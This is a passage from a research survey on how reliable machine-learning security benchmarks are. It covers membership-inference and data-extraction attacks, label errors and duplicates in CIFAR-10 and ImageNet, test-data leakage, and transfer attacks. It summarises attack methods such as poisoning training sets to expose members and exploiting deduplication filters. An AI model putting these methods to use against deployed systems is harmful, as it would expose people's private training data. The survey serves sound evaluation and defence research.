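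They also argued for scoring attacks by how many members they find while wrongly accusing only 0.1% of non-members, because an attacker who wants to expose someone needs a few confident answers more than many weak ones. By this measure, their attack found 8.4% of members and the simple loss test found practically none. With 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members, that means about 2,100 correct accusations and 25 false ones. Average accuracy over all pictures showed only a small improvement, from 59.4% for the loss test to 63.8% for their attack, where guessing would give 50%. On CIFAR-100, where the models fit their training pictures more closely relative to new ones, the attack found 27.6% of members at the same rate of false accusations.

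The attacker is helped by having 256 comparison networks that share the victim's design and are trained on the same dataset, including many of the victim's own training pictures. In *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, Sajjad Zarifzadeh, Philippe Liu and Reza Shokri later reduced the computation needed, getting strong results with a few comparison networks and sometimes with just one.

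An attacker who can add pictures to the training set can learn far more about what else it contains. In *Truth Serum*, also from 2022, Florian Tramèr, Reza Shokri and colleagues inserted eight mislabelled copies of a target picture into CIFAR-10 before the model was trained on it. The share of targets that the attack could identify as training data, again at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, rose from 7% to 59%. The wrong labels make the target an outlier, so the model's output for it depends heavily on whether the training set also contained the correctly labelled original.

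Tests of privacy defences, like tests of robustness, have made defences look stronger than they are. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024), Michael Aerni, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr retested several defences on CIFAR-10. They adapted the attack to each defence and measured leakage for the most vulnerable pictures instead of the average one. They found that earlier tests had understated the leakage by up to a factor of ten. None of the defences did better than a well-tuned version of DP-SGD, a training method that limits each picture's influence and adds random noise, even when DP-SGD used too little noise to give a meaningful formal guarantee.

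### Training pictures recovered from image generators

Unlike a classifier, which outputs only labels, an image generator can output a picture from its training data. In the 2023 paper *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nicholas Carlini, Jamie Hayes and colleagues trained 16 diffusion models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's training set. They used these models, which make pictures by gradually removing noise, to generate about a million pictures in all, then looked for near-copies of training pictures.

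Pixel distance alone is a poor test of copying, because a mostly blue picture is close to every picture of an empty sky. "Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" therefore compared a generated picture's distance to its nearest training picture with its average distance to the 50 nearest, and counted a copy only if the nearest was unusually close by comparison. It found copies of 1,280 different CIFAR-10 training pictures, about 2.6% of the training set. When near-duplicates were removed before training, the number fell to 986, so repetition explains some of the copying but not most of it.

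They also compared the diffusion models with generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of generator. Among about a million pictures from each model, they found 232 and 301 copies for two public diffusion models, and between 49 and 150 for five GANs. The diffusion models mostly made better pictures too, but the best GAN matched the quality of the better diffusion model with half as many copies, so better pictures don't necessarily require more memorising.

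The researchers recognised the copies by comparing the output with the training pictures, which a real attacker doesn't have. The test therefore measures how much training data a model leaks, but an attacker would still have to work out which of a million generated pictures were copies. Membership inference could help with that. In the same study, it worked much better on diffusion models than it had on classifiers, identifying about 70% of the training pictures while wrongly flagging 1% of other pictures.

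Xiangming Gu, Chao Du and colleagues studied why diffusion models memorise training pictures in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023). A model that minimised its training loss perfectly would produce only training pictures, so it makes new ones only because it falls short of that minimum. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, models memorised more when the training set was smaller. Giving each picture a random label also increased memorisation sharply, perhaps because the label identified the picture. A count such as 1,280 therefore applies only to one dataset size and training method.

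### Names recovered from speech recognisers

Speech recognisers can leak words from their training transcripts. In *Extracting Targeted Training Data from ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It* (2022), Ehsan Amid, Om Thakkar and colleagues at Google trained a recogniser on LibriSpeech. They then replaced people's names in the training recordings with noise and ran the recogniser on the altered audio. It could produce a missing name only by having memorised it or by guessing from the surrounding words.

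The recogniser output the correct name 11.8% of the time, and some name from the training data 55.2% of the time. In a harder test with artificial speech and partial transcripts from the test set, the figures were 2.5% and 47.7%. The gap between the two figures in each test matters because a recogniser that has learned that a name usually follows "Mr" will often output a common one, which reveals little about any particular recording. LibriSpeech makes such guesses easier than private recordings might, because a novel repeats its characters' names hundreds of times. The drop from 11.8% to 2.5% is some evidence of memorising, though the artificial voices could account for part of it.

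The researchers could largely prevent the leak by leaving out random words during training and adding background noise to the recordings, with about the same accuracy on ordinary speech. In *Noise Masking Attacks and Defenses for Pretrained Speech Models* (2024), Matthew Jagielski, Om Thakkar and Lun Wang attacked a model pretrained only on sound. They trained it further to transcribe and then masked names as before. The finished recogniser produced private words from the pretraining recordings, even though it had never been given their transcripts.

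## How do wrong labels, duplicates and leaked test data distort the results?

Some test labels are wrong, some test pictures have near-copies in the training set, and some models have trained on the test data. These faults distort the results because researchers score attacks on the assumption that every label is right and that the model has never seen the test items. Most scores change by a few points or less, but the faults can invalidate a membership-inference test.

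### How many labels are wrong?

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten datasets, including CIFAR-10's test set and ImageNet's validation set. To avoid the cost of checking every picture by hand, they flagged those whose labels conflicted with a classifier's predictions. Five Mechanical Turk workers then judged whether each flagged picture showed the given label, the classifier's suggestion, both or neither. The given label counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose it.

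| | CIFAR-10 test set | ImageNet validation set |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 275 | 5,440 |
| Confirmed errors | 54 (0.54%) | 2,916 (5.83%) |
| – suggested label was right instead | 18 | 1,428 |
| – both labels were right | 0 | 597 |
| – neither label was right | 4 | 293 |
| – no majority | 32 | 598 |

These counts are minimums, because the workers saw only flagged pictures. For ImageNet, experts also reviewed a sample of unflagged pictures and found problems with 16% of the labels, so Northcutt and colleagues estimated the true error rate at near 20%. But in more than half of those problem cases, both labels were right. If only labels that don't fit the picture at all count as errors, the expert review implies a rate of about 9%.

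*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough audit so far, gives a similar figure. Seven trained annotators went through the whole validation set, drew boxes around the objects, and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those of the 3.8% of pictures that showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. The annotators were not experts on snakes or dog breeds, and they saw suggestions from AI models while they worked, so some of the new labels are probably wrong too.

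Wrong labels generally make classifiers look weaker and untargeted attacks look stronger, because a classifier that correctly identifies a mislabelled picture is marked wrong. The best ImageNet defence fails on about 38% of pictures at a perturbation limit of 4/255, and wrong labels could explain up to a third of those failures. On CIFAR-10, the best defence loses 25 percentage points, and known label errors could explain only about half a point of that.

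### Pictures with several right answers

Many ImageNet pictures show objects from more than one class. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues collected new labels that allow more than one class per picture in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020). They used a range of models to propose labels for each picture, and kept the original label if all the models agreed with it. For the other 24,889 pictures, five people judged whether each proposed label applied. About 29% of these re-labelled pictures had several valid labels, either because they showed several objects or because ImageNet has classes that mean the same thing, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

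Estimates of how many ImageNet pictures fit several labels depend on how thoroughly people check. Volkov and colleagues found several labels for 33.3% of the validation set, while the earlier audits they cite found between 11% and 21.6%.

Images that show several objects distort the results of untargeted attacks most. In ImageNet, more than three-quarters of the pictures labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. If an attack changes the classifier's answer from "desktop computer" to "monitor", the usual scoring counts that as a success, even though the new answer is also correct. Targeted attacks largely avoid the problem because a target picked at random from 1,000 classes is rarely in the picture. CIFAR-10 also avoids it because the students who labelled it rejected pictures with two prominent objects.

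Classifiers also learn which of several right answers the labellers tended to choose. According to Beyer and colleagues, a model that picked at random among the valid labels would score about 30% on "desktop computer", but one of the best models of the time scored 71%. Each extra point of accuracy on the original ImageNet labels came with 0.86 points on their new labels among the weaker half of their models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half, so part of the later progress came from learning the labellers' habits.

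Researchers could fix most of this by counting an untargeted attack as a success only if the new answer is outside the full set of valid labels. Both sets of new labels are public.

### An example with 5% wrong labels

Suppose a test set has 1,000 pictures and 50 of the labels are wrong. A model that always identifies the true object, even under attack, will have 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. An untargeted attack will seem to succeed on the 50 mislabelled pictures even if it changes no pixels.

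Model B makes 10 mistakes on the 950 correctly labelled pictures. On 20 of the other 50, it gives the same wrong answer as the label.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the label, 950 correctly labelled pictures | 950 | 940 |
| Matches the label, 50 wrongly labelled pictures | 0 | 20 |
| Score | 95% | 96% |
| True objects named | 1,000 | at most 970 |

Model B scores higher although it is the worse classifier. This can happen in practice because label errors follow patterns that a model can learn from the training set.

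In general, let e be the share of wrong labels and g the better model's lead on correctly labelled pictures. The worse model comes out ahead if it matches the wrong labels more often than the better one does, by a margin of more than

g · (1 − e) / e

With 5% wrong labels, model B can outscore model A only if its margin over A in the share of wrong labels matched is more than 19 times A's lead on correctly labelled examples. A leads by about 1.05 percentage points, so B needed to match just over 20% of the wrong labels, and it matched 40%. B cannot outscore A if A's lead exceeds 5.3 points. That limit is about half a point for CIFAR-10, which has 0.54% wrong labels. It is 13.6 points for ImageNet, which has 12%, but a reversal at that lead would require one model to match every wrong label and the other to match none. The same calculation works for robust accuracy, as long as all the answers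 are those given under attack.

Northcutt and colleagues found that stronger models reproduce wrong labels more often. They ranked 34 models on only the mislabelled ImageNet pictures that had a clear correct label. NASNet came first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. Some reversal is unavoidable, because a model can't match both labels. The choice of pictures may also have favoured ResNet-18, since they were flagged using a related network, ResNet-50. On the whole validation set, ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 only if the share of these mislabelled pictures rose from 2.9% to about 9%.

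### Counting only pictures the model got right

When a study leaves out the pictures that a model got wrong before the attack, it excludes all 50 wrongly labelled pictures for model A, because the model's answers never matched their labels. The attack's success rate then falls from 5% to zero, as it should.

The filter works because wrong labels are concentrated among the pictures that models "fail" on. *ImageNet-Hard* is a test set of pictures chosen to be difficult for models. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) traced thousands of them to ImageNet's validation set and checked them against the labels from Volkov and colleagues. Of the 5,464 that could be checked, 32% had no correct label. The figure was 39% under the older labels from Beyer and colleagues, compared with 6% for the whole validation set.

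But the filter keeps the 20 pictures for which model B's prediction matched a wrong label. If an attack changes B's prediction to the true object in one of them, the study counts the correction as a successful attack. The filter also keeps the pictures of desktop computers whose predicted label an attack can change to "monitor". And because each model is left with a different set of pictures, success rates are harder to compare across models.

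### Wrong labels in the training set

Training labels also contain errors, and these could actually make a model less robust, not just make it appear so. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) found in experiments that networks that fitted wrong training labels became much easier to attack, while their ordinary test error grew more slowly. *Soften to Defend* (2024) shows mislabelled CIFAR-10 training pictures, such as a dog labelled "cat", and argues that such labels worsen overfitting in adversarial training.

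*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with extra images still worked well when half the extra labels were wrong, and robust accuracy fell by less than 10%. If CIFAR-10's training labels are about as accurate as its test labels, errors in the training labels probably matter little.

### Near-duplicates in CIFAR-10

Krizhevsky's duplicate filter missed some near-copies, and the random split often put one copy in the training set and the other in the test set. To find these copies, Barz and Denzler (*Do We Train on Test Data?*, 2019) trained a network on CIFAR-10 and used its internal features to match each test picture with the most similar training picture. One person then inspected the pairs, starting with the closest, and stopped after 20 unrelated pairs in a row.

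One study found that 286 CIFAR-10 test pictures had a duplicate in the training set and another 39 had one in the test set, together 3.25% of the test set. None were exact copies, and most came from the same photograph with a different crop or colour balance. An earlier study put the share at 8%, presumably with a looser definition of a duplicate. ResNet-110, a standard network, made no mistakes on the test pictures with a duplicate in the training set, compared with an error rate of 5.3% on the full test set.

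Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new pictures from Tiny Images and called the result ciFAIR. The error rates of six networks rose by 0.41 percentage points on average.

That probably overstates the effect of memorising. If the 286 pictures were dropped, ResNet-110's error rate would rise by 0.15 points, but on ciFAIR it rose by 0.51. The network must therefore have got at least 51 of the roughly 325 new pictures wrong, or about 16%, so the new pictures were harder than average. One likely reason is that Barz and Denzler accepted only pictures that didn't closely resemble any existing one.

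They didn't test attacks, but adversarial training on a duplicate should also help a model withstand attacks on the matching test picture. Even if a model with 70% robust accuracy withstands the attack on all 286 duplicated test pictures, its robust accuracy on the other 9,714 is 69.1%, so the duplicates add less than one percentage point.

### Why a twin spoils a membership-inference test

If an image was not in the training set but a near-copy was, the model's loss on the image is still low. A membership-inference attack then classifies the image as a member. The researcher counts this as a false positive, although the attack detected a real effect of training on the near-copy.

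Even a few such pictures can distort the results, because the 0.1% false-positive rate that Carlini, Chien and colleagues recommend allows only 25 false positives on CIFAR-10. Duplicates within the training set matter too, since the members and non-members are random halves of it. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) reports that a standard tool removed 5,275 duplicates from that set. If these all came in pairs, about 2,600 non-members would have a duplicate in the half used for training. To keep the false positives down to 25, the researcher may have to set a threshold so strict that the attack misses many real members and looks weaker than it is.

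*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how near-duplicates affect attacks that guess whether a given picture was in the training set. It uses CIFAR-10, with eight altered copies of each target picture. The attack's threshold was set using networks trained on neither the target nor its copies, so that it should wrongly flag 5% of non-members as members. When the copies were in the training set, the attack flagged 59% of non-members and 61% of members, so it could barely tell the two groups apart.

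They then gave the attacker comparison networks that had also trained on the copies. The false accusations fell to 11%, but so did the correct ones. Once a classifier has learned from good copies, the original adds almost nothing that an attack could detect. Most CIFAR-10 pictures have fewer than eight copies, but Liu and colleagues found a smaller effect with just one.

The attack from Carlini, Chien and colleagues handles duplicates better than a fixed threshold does. Each of its comparison networks is trained on a random half of the data, so about half of the networks that weren't trained on a picture will have been trained on its duplicate. This should prevent many false claims that a picture was in the training data, but it also makes the networks trained on the picture harder to tell from those that weren't.

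The simplest remedy is to remove duplicates before splitting the data. For image generators trained on web pictures, *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) instead drops every non-member that has a near-copy in the training data.

When a model's owner removes duplicates from the training data, this can reveal whether a particular picture was in it, if an attacker can add pictures to that data. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) shows this on CIFAR-10. The attacker adds near-copies of a target picture. If the target is in the dataset, a filter that deletes every duplicated picture also deletes the added copies, so the attacker only has to find out whether the model trained on them. Membership inference with this method was nearly perfect.

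### ImageNet pictures that models have already seen

ImageNet's duplicates, by contrast, lower clean accuracy. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) reports that 789 validation pictures have an identical copy in the training set, and that 778 of them have a different label from their copy. The ImageNet team presumably removed duplicates within each class but not between classes. ResNet-50 matched the validation label for only 29% of the 778, apparently because it had memorised the training label. Without the 789 pictures, its accuracy would rise from 80.4% to 81.2%.

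Models trained on web pictures may have seen test pictures during training. Ramos and colleagues found identical or nearly identical versions of 4.64% of ImageNet's test pictures in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web pictures. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reports only 0.14% for the validation set, but it counts only copies that differ by a small shift or crop, while Ramos and colleagues also count pairs such as two shots of the same object.

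To see whether leaked pictures inflate scores, Ramos and colleagues tested OpenCLIP, a model trained on LAION to match pictures with text. It classified 67.7% of the leaked validation pictures correctly and 53.5% of the others. The leaked pictures raised its overall score by about 0.6 points. That figure may overstate the effect of memorising, since pictures that appear in several places on the web may be easier to recognise.

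OpenAI trained its original CLIP on a private collection. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that overlap between this collection and a test set rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1%, though the developers couldn't check how many duplicates their detector had missed. According to *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification* (2024), the developers found no significant overlap with ImageNet but about 5% with CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10's pictures came from the same web searches as CIFAR-100's, so a similar overlap is plausible. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) says the developers' analysis isn't rigorous because it assumes that overlapping pictures are otherwise like the rest of the test set.

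These studies measured accuracy without an attack. If a model is also harder to fool on pictures it has seen, leaked test pictures will make its robust accuracy too high, but with under 5% of pictures leaked the effect should be small. Leaks are a bigger problem for membership inference. If a model started from web-trained weights, some of the "non-members" in the test set may have been in its training data, so the dataset's split no longer reliably shows which examples are members.

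### LibriSpeech's books in language models

Some newer speech recognisers use a large language model to write the transcript. LibriSpeech's transcripts come from Project Gutenberg, as does some of the text that many language models train on. *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues, 2025) searched the Pile, a large public collection of training text, for the 210 books behind LibriSpeech's development and test sets. The books it found contain the transcripts of 6,873 of the 11,126 recordings, or 62%.

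Public language models trained on the Pile gave slightly higher probabilities to the leaked LibriSpeech sentences than to the others. But so did simple word-statistics models trained on neither group, so the leaked sentences may just be easier to predict. To test whether leakage itself has an effect, Tseng and colleagues trained pairs of language models from scratch, adding 82 of the LibriSpeech books to the training text of one model in each pair. The models trained with the books consistently gave higher probabilities to sentences from them than the models trained without them did.

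The effect on transcription was much less clear. Training the largest language model on the books reduced the word error rate on leaked test-clean sentences from 3.94% to 3.50%. But the rate on the other test-clean sentences fell almost as much, from 3.96% to 3.61%, and on leaked test-other sentences it rose slightly, from 6.85% to 6.97%. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the change in probabilities was usually too small to alter which transcript ranked first.

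They did not attack the recognisers, so any effect on attacks has to be inferred. A recogniser trained on text that includes the true sentence might recover it more easily from noisy audio, which would make untargeted attacks look weaker. If the attacker's target is another LibriSpeech transcript, as in the experiments by Qin and colleagues, a recogniser trained on the books could be easier to attack. Leakage could also spoil the test in which researchers mask names in the recordings, because a language model trained on the novel might fill in a character's name. Recognisers whose only training text came from LibriSpeech's own training data don't have this problem.

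### Do the rankings survive?

The usual reply to these complaints is that the faults affect all models about equally, so the order stays the same. For clean accuracy, this is mostly right:

- Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 ImageNet models and 13 CIFAR-10 models, and found the rankings essentially unchanged after they removed or corrected the wrong labels.
- On ciFAIR, only two of the six networks that Barz and Denzler tested swapped places, and their original error rates had differed by 0.01 points.
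- Beyer and colleagues list 30 results under both sets of ImageNet labels. Apart from one tie, the order changes only for two neighbouring pairs, each less than half a point apart.

The newest ImageNet labels change model rankings more. Volkov and colleagues tested ten models, and the top two and bottom three kept their places. The five in between, which had been within 2.2 points of each other, all changed rank. The two trained on ImageNet's original labels fell two places each, while the three trained on captioned web images rose.

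None of these studies re-scored an attack, so the evidence about attacks is only indirect. When researchers compare two attacks on the same model and images, a wrong label or a duplicate affects both, so their ranking should usually hold. Comparisons of two defences are less reliable if one was trained on extra web data, especially when their scores differ by less than a percentage point. Rankings of membership-inference attacks are the least reliable, because a few dozen duplicates can determine the result at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

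## Do image results hold for other pictures and for systems in use?

A model's score under attack on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet applies to one set of pictures and, in most tests, to an attacker who has the model's weights and may change each picture only slightly. Researchers have tested fairly thoroughly whether such scores carry over to other pictures and models, but they have much less evidence about real attackers and commercial systems.

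### New pictures of the same kind

The mildest test is to collect new test pictures in the same way as the old ones. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 pictures from Tiny Images, which its creators later withdrew, and two of the researchers did the job that student labellers had done for the original. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 pictures uploaded to the photo site Flickr in roughly the same years as the originals, and had Mechanical Turk workers select them in a close copy of the original task.

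They then tested a decade's worth of classifiers on the old and new pictures, without attacking any of them.

| Model | Accuracy on original pictures | Accuracy on new pictures | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: best model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10: Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| ImageNet: best model tested | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
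| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. A straight line predicts the new accuracy well (in per cent):

CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × original − 72.7

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × original − 20.2

Both slopes are above 1, so the accuracy gap between two models is wider on the new pictures. If two CIFAR-10 models score 93% and 97% on the original test set, the line predicts about 84.5% and 91.2% on the new one.

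This is evidence against a common suspicion, that years of tuning on the same test pictures had made progress look larger than it was. Recht and colleagues split the difference in error rate between the old test set S and the new one S′ into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

D and D′ are the wider populations of pictures that the two sets come from. The first part is the effect of tuning models to S, the second is a real difference between the populations, and the third is chance, which accounts for only about a point. The newest models had the most tuning behind them but lost the least, the opposite of what we would expect if tuning were the main cause. (Tuning could still have raised every model's original score by the same amount.) That leaves the second part as the main cause, meaning that the new pictures were harder.

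A small change in how pictures were selected for the new ImageNet set had a large effect on accuracy. The researchers made three versions of the set, which differed in how many workers had agreed that a picture showed its class, and checked all three by hand for wrong labels. Accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original set when average agreement was 73%, 3.2 points lower when it was 85%, and 2.1 points higher when it was 93%.

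Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later traced most of the ImageNet drop to this step. About ten workers judged each picture, so the measured agreement was partly due to chance. Pictures straight from a web search are also worse on average than pictures already in ImageNet, so a new picture that matches an old one on measured agreement probably has lower true agreement. After they corrected for this, about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

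Recht and colleagues also tested the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues. Its accuracy on new, unaltered pictures fell almost exactly on the line for ordinary models, so training it to resist tiny changes had neither helped nor hurt. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) similarly found that accuracy on the original kind of picture was the best predictor of accuracy on other kinds, and that accuracy on attacked pictures added no significant information.

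### Does robust accuracy follow the same pattern?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, attacked 706 models on pictures unlike those they had trained on. Nearly all the models had been trained to resist attacks at the usual budgets: 396 for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, 239 for CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 and 56 for ImageNet. The test pictures came from four alternative datasets each for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. These included both of the new test sets from Recht and colleagues, drawings and paintings, and objects against odd backgrounds. The researchers also damaged the original test pictures in 15 ways, such as blur, fog and noise, at five strengths each. AutoAttack would have taken too long on so many sets, so they used MM5, an attack that is about 32 times faster and whose scores differed from AutoAttack's by 0.16 points on average.

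Average robust accuracy fell by 18 points for the ℓ∞ models on CIFAR-10, 20 for the ℓ2 models and 27 for ImageNet. These averages reflect a harsher change than switching to new but similar photographs, because damaged pictures count for half the weight. One of the ImageNet alternatives also consists of pictures its creators chose because classifiers get them wrong.

For most kinds of change, robust accuracy on the original pictures predicted robust accuracy on the changed ones, with a straight line explaining over 90% of the variation between models. The line fitted less well for fog, low contrast, noise and artistic pictures. So the general pattern Recht and colleagues found, that scores drop but a much better model usually stays better, also holds under attack.

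However, the leads of the better models shrank, whereas in the earlier study they grew. The robust accuracy of the best ℓ∞ model for CIFAR-10 fell from 70.7% to 44.4%, and that of the weakest model in the main results table fell from 43.3% to 25.3%, so the gap between them narrowed from 27 points to 19. Li and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns, since the best models lose the most points. But the best model kept a slightly larger share of its robust accuracy (63%) than the weakest did (58%).

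Small leads can disappear when the pictures change. The models in third to seventh place scored between 66.0 and 67.7% on the original CIFAR-10 pictures. On the changed pictures they all scored between 42.3 and 42.7%, and the models that had been third and fourth scored lowest of the five. A lead of a point or two on a leaderboard is therefore very weak evidence of which defence would do better elsewhere.

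A few models also deviated sharply from the pattern. One network lost 46 points of robust accuracy when the pictures contained random noise, compared with an average loss of 9. Three other networks trained with the same method did not show a similar drop, so a developer couldn't have predicted the failure from the method alone.

Li and colleagues extended the lines to a hypothetical model with perfect robust accuracy on the original pictures. It would score only 66% on the changed CIFAR-10 pictures and 43% on the changed ImageNet ones. This is a long extrapolation, because the best scores on the original pictures were about 71% for CIFAR-10 and 60% for ImageNet. It also assumes that future defences will work like current ones.

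### Does CIFAR-10 predict ImageNet?

ImageNet has larger pictures and far more classes than CIFAR-10, and attacks on it usually have a smaller ℓ∞ budget. If a result changes from one dataset to the other, it is hard to tell which difference caused it.

*AttackBench* gives the best evidence on whether attack rankings agree between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It scores each attack by how close it comes to the smallest successful changes found by any attack. Under each of the ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, the attack that came first on CIFAR-10 also came first on ImageNet. Under ℓ1, the top two on CIFAR-10 swapped places on ImageNet, where their scores were less than a point apart.

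Part of this agreement comes from the design of the test. To save computation, the researchers ran only 35 implementations on ImageNet, compared with 102 on CIFAR-10, and left out some that had done badly on CIFAR-10. They would have missed any of these that worked well on ImageNet.

Some attacks that did well on CIFAR-10 did much worse on ImageNet. The success rate of VFGA, a fast attack that changes only a few pixel values, fell from 94.4% on CIFAR-10 to 63.6% on ImageNet. For another attack, APGD, the drop depended on the implementation. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, its original code and a version from another library both scored around 97%. On ImageNet, the library version still scored 97%, but the original code scored 39.1%, possibly because the two versions use different losses by default.

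Rankings of defences are harder to compare across the two datasets, because a network trained for CIFAR-10's ten classes can't classify ImageNet pictures. Researchers would have to train networks for both datasets with each of many methods. The only defence that Dong and colleagues tested on both was JPEG compression, which re-saves a picture to try to remove the attacker's changes. It is encouraging that MeanSparse leads RobustBench's ℓ∞ leaderboards for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but one method's success doesn't show that the other defences would rank in the same order.

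### Are attacks on larger pictures easier to detect?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, give another reason to doubt that CIFAR-10 results apply to larger pictures. They argue that AutoAttack changes pictures so strongly that a real service could detect the changes, and that these changes become easier to detect as pictures get larger.

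Their detector uses a Fourier transform, which breaks a picture into patterns ranging from coarse to fine. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, then learns from the strength of each pattern to tell attacked pictures from ordinary ones. The researchers calculate an attack's success rate under detection by multiplying its success rate by the share of attacked pictures that the detector misses. An attack that always fools the network but gets past the detector only 11% of the time has a rate of 11%.

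| Pictures | AutoAttack's success without a detector | Success with the detector | Ordinary pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 pixels | 100% | 0% | 8% |
| ImageNet, shrunk to 32×32 | 100% | 11.0% | 34% |
| ImageNet, shrunk to 64×64 | 100% | 4.3% | 39% |

(The last column follows from the F1 scores in the study, which combine missed attacks and false alarms.)

These results give only weak support to the argument about size. When the ImageNet pictures grew from 32 to 64 pixels across, the detector missed fewer attacks but flagged more ordinary pictures, so its overall accuracy rose only from 77.5% to 78.2%. A photo service couldn't use a detector that rejects a third of its customers' pictures. AutoAttack was also easiest to detect on CIFAR-10, so size can't be the only factor.

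Other results in the study are more convincing. Against BIM, a simpler multi-step gradient attack, the detector's F1 score rose from 79 to 84 to 91% as the ImageNet pictures grew from 32 to 64 to 128 pixels. A second detector, which also used the network's internal features, caught almost every picture from AutoAttack at 32 and 64 pixels with hardly any false alarms. The first detector missed about half the pictures from DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier, at both sizes.

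But none of these attacks tried to avoid the detector. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detectors, mostly with attacks that took the detector into account. Lorenz and colleagues also attacked an undefended network, which an attacker could probably have fooled with much less than 8/255. They tried smaller budgets too, and still thought AutoAttack's changes were too strong. Their study shows that a careless attacker could be caught, but it didn't compare any defences, so it doesn't show that their ranking would change on larger pictures.

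### Attacks on models the attacker hasn't seen

Most scores on RobustBench assume that the attacker has the model's weights. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied transfer attacks, which need only one query and no access to the model's weights. They consider these attacks the most realistic threat because companies usually keep their weights secret and can limit queries.

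They ran nine transfer attacks on 163 target models. For CIFAR-10, 12 were undefended and 66 defended; for ImageNet, 68 were undefended and 17 defended. They used another 18 models as surrogates and kept to RobustBench's usual budgets. Most earlier tests of transfer attacks had used only undefended surrogates, so the researchers also used the least robust, median and most robust defended models available for each dataset.

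The table shows how often the targets gave wrong answers. The defended surrogate is the median one, except in the last column, which gives the highest figure for any attack and surrogate.

| Target models | No attack | Undefended surrogate, average attack | Defended surrogate, average attack | Most damaging combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 26.8% | 98.4% |
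| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 21.3% | 29.5% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 32.4% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.6% | 36.5% |

On both datasets, attackers did best when their surrogate was of the same type as the target, defended or undefended. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack with an undefended surrogate added 4.6 points of error, while the best with a defended surrogate added 17.2. On ImageNet the figures were 3.7 and 8.2. Earlier studies had therefore made defended models look considerably safer from transfer attacks than they were. The researchers also tried ten more defended surrogates, from weak to strong, and found no consistent relation between a surrogate's robustness and how well its attacks transferred.

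Transfer attacks did less damage on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The most damaging attack on undefended models added 92 points of error on CIFAR-10 and 47 on ImageNet. The ImageNet budget is half as large, which probably explains some of the difference. The undefended CIFAR-10 models also all came from one code collection, so they may have been more alike. The study can't separate these causes, but it shows that a transfer rate from CIFAR-10 isn't a good estimate for ImageNet.

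The best attack for testing a known model isn't necessarily the best for fooling an unknown one. Undefended target models misclassified 51% of the pictures that AutoAttack altered using an undefended ImageNet surrogate. They misclassified 71% when the attack was Admix, which is designed to transfer between models.

Fenaux and colleagues also asked whether a company should reveal that it has defended its model, since this lets an attacker choose a matching surrogate. They used game theory to compare disclosure with secrecy, where the company sometimes uses an undefended model to keep the attacker guessing. Disclosure lowered accuracy under attack for 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, but never by much more than one point. Revealing more about the defence might lower it further.

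All the surrogates were trained for the same task as their targets, and mostly on the same pictures. Someone attacking a company's private model may not know its classes or have similar training data, so these transfer rates are probably higher than they could expect.

### Would a real attacker make small changes?

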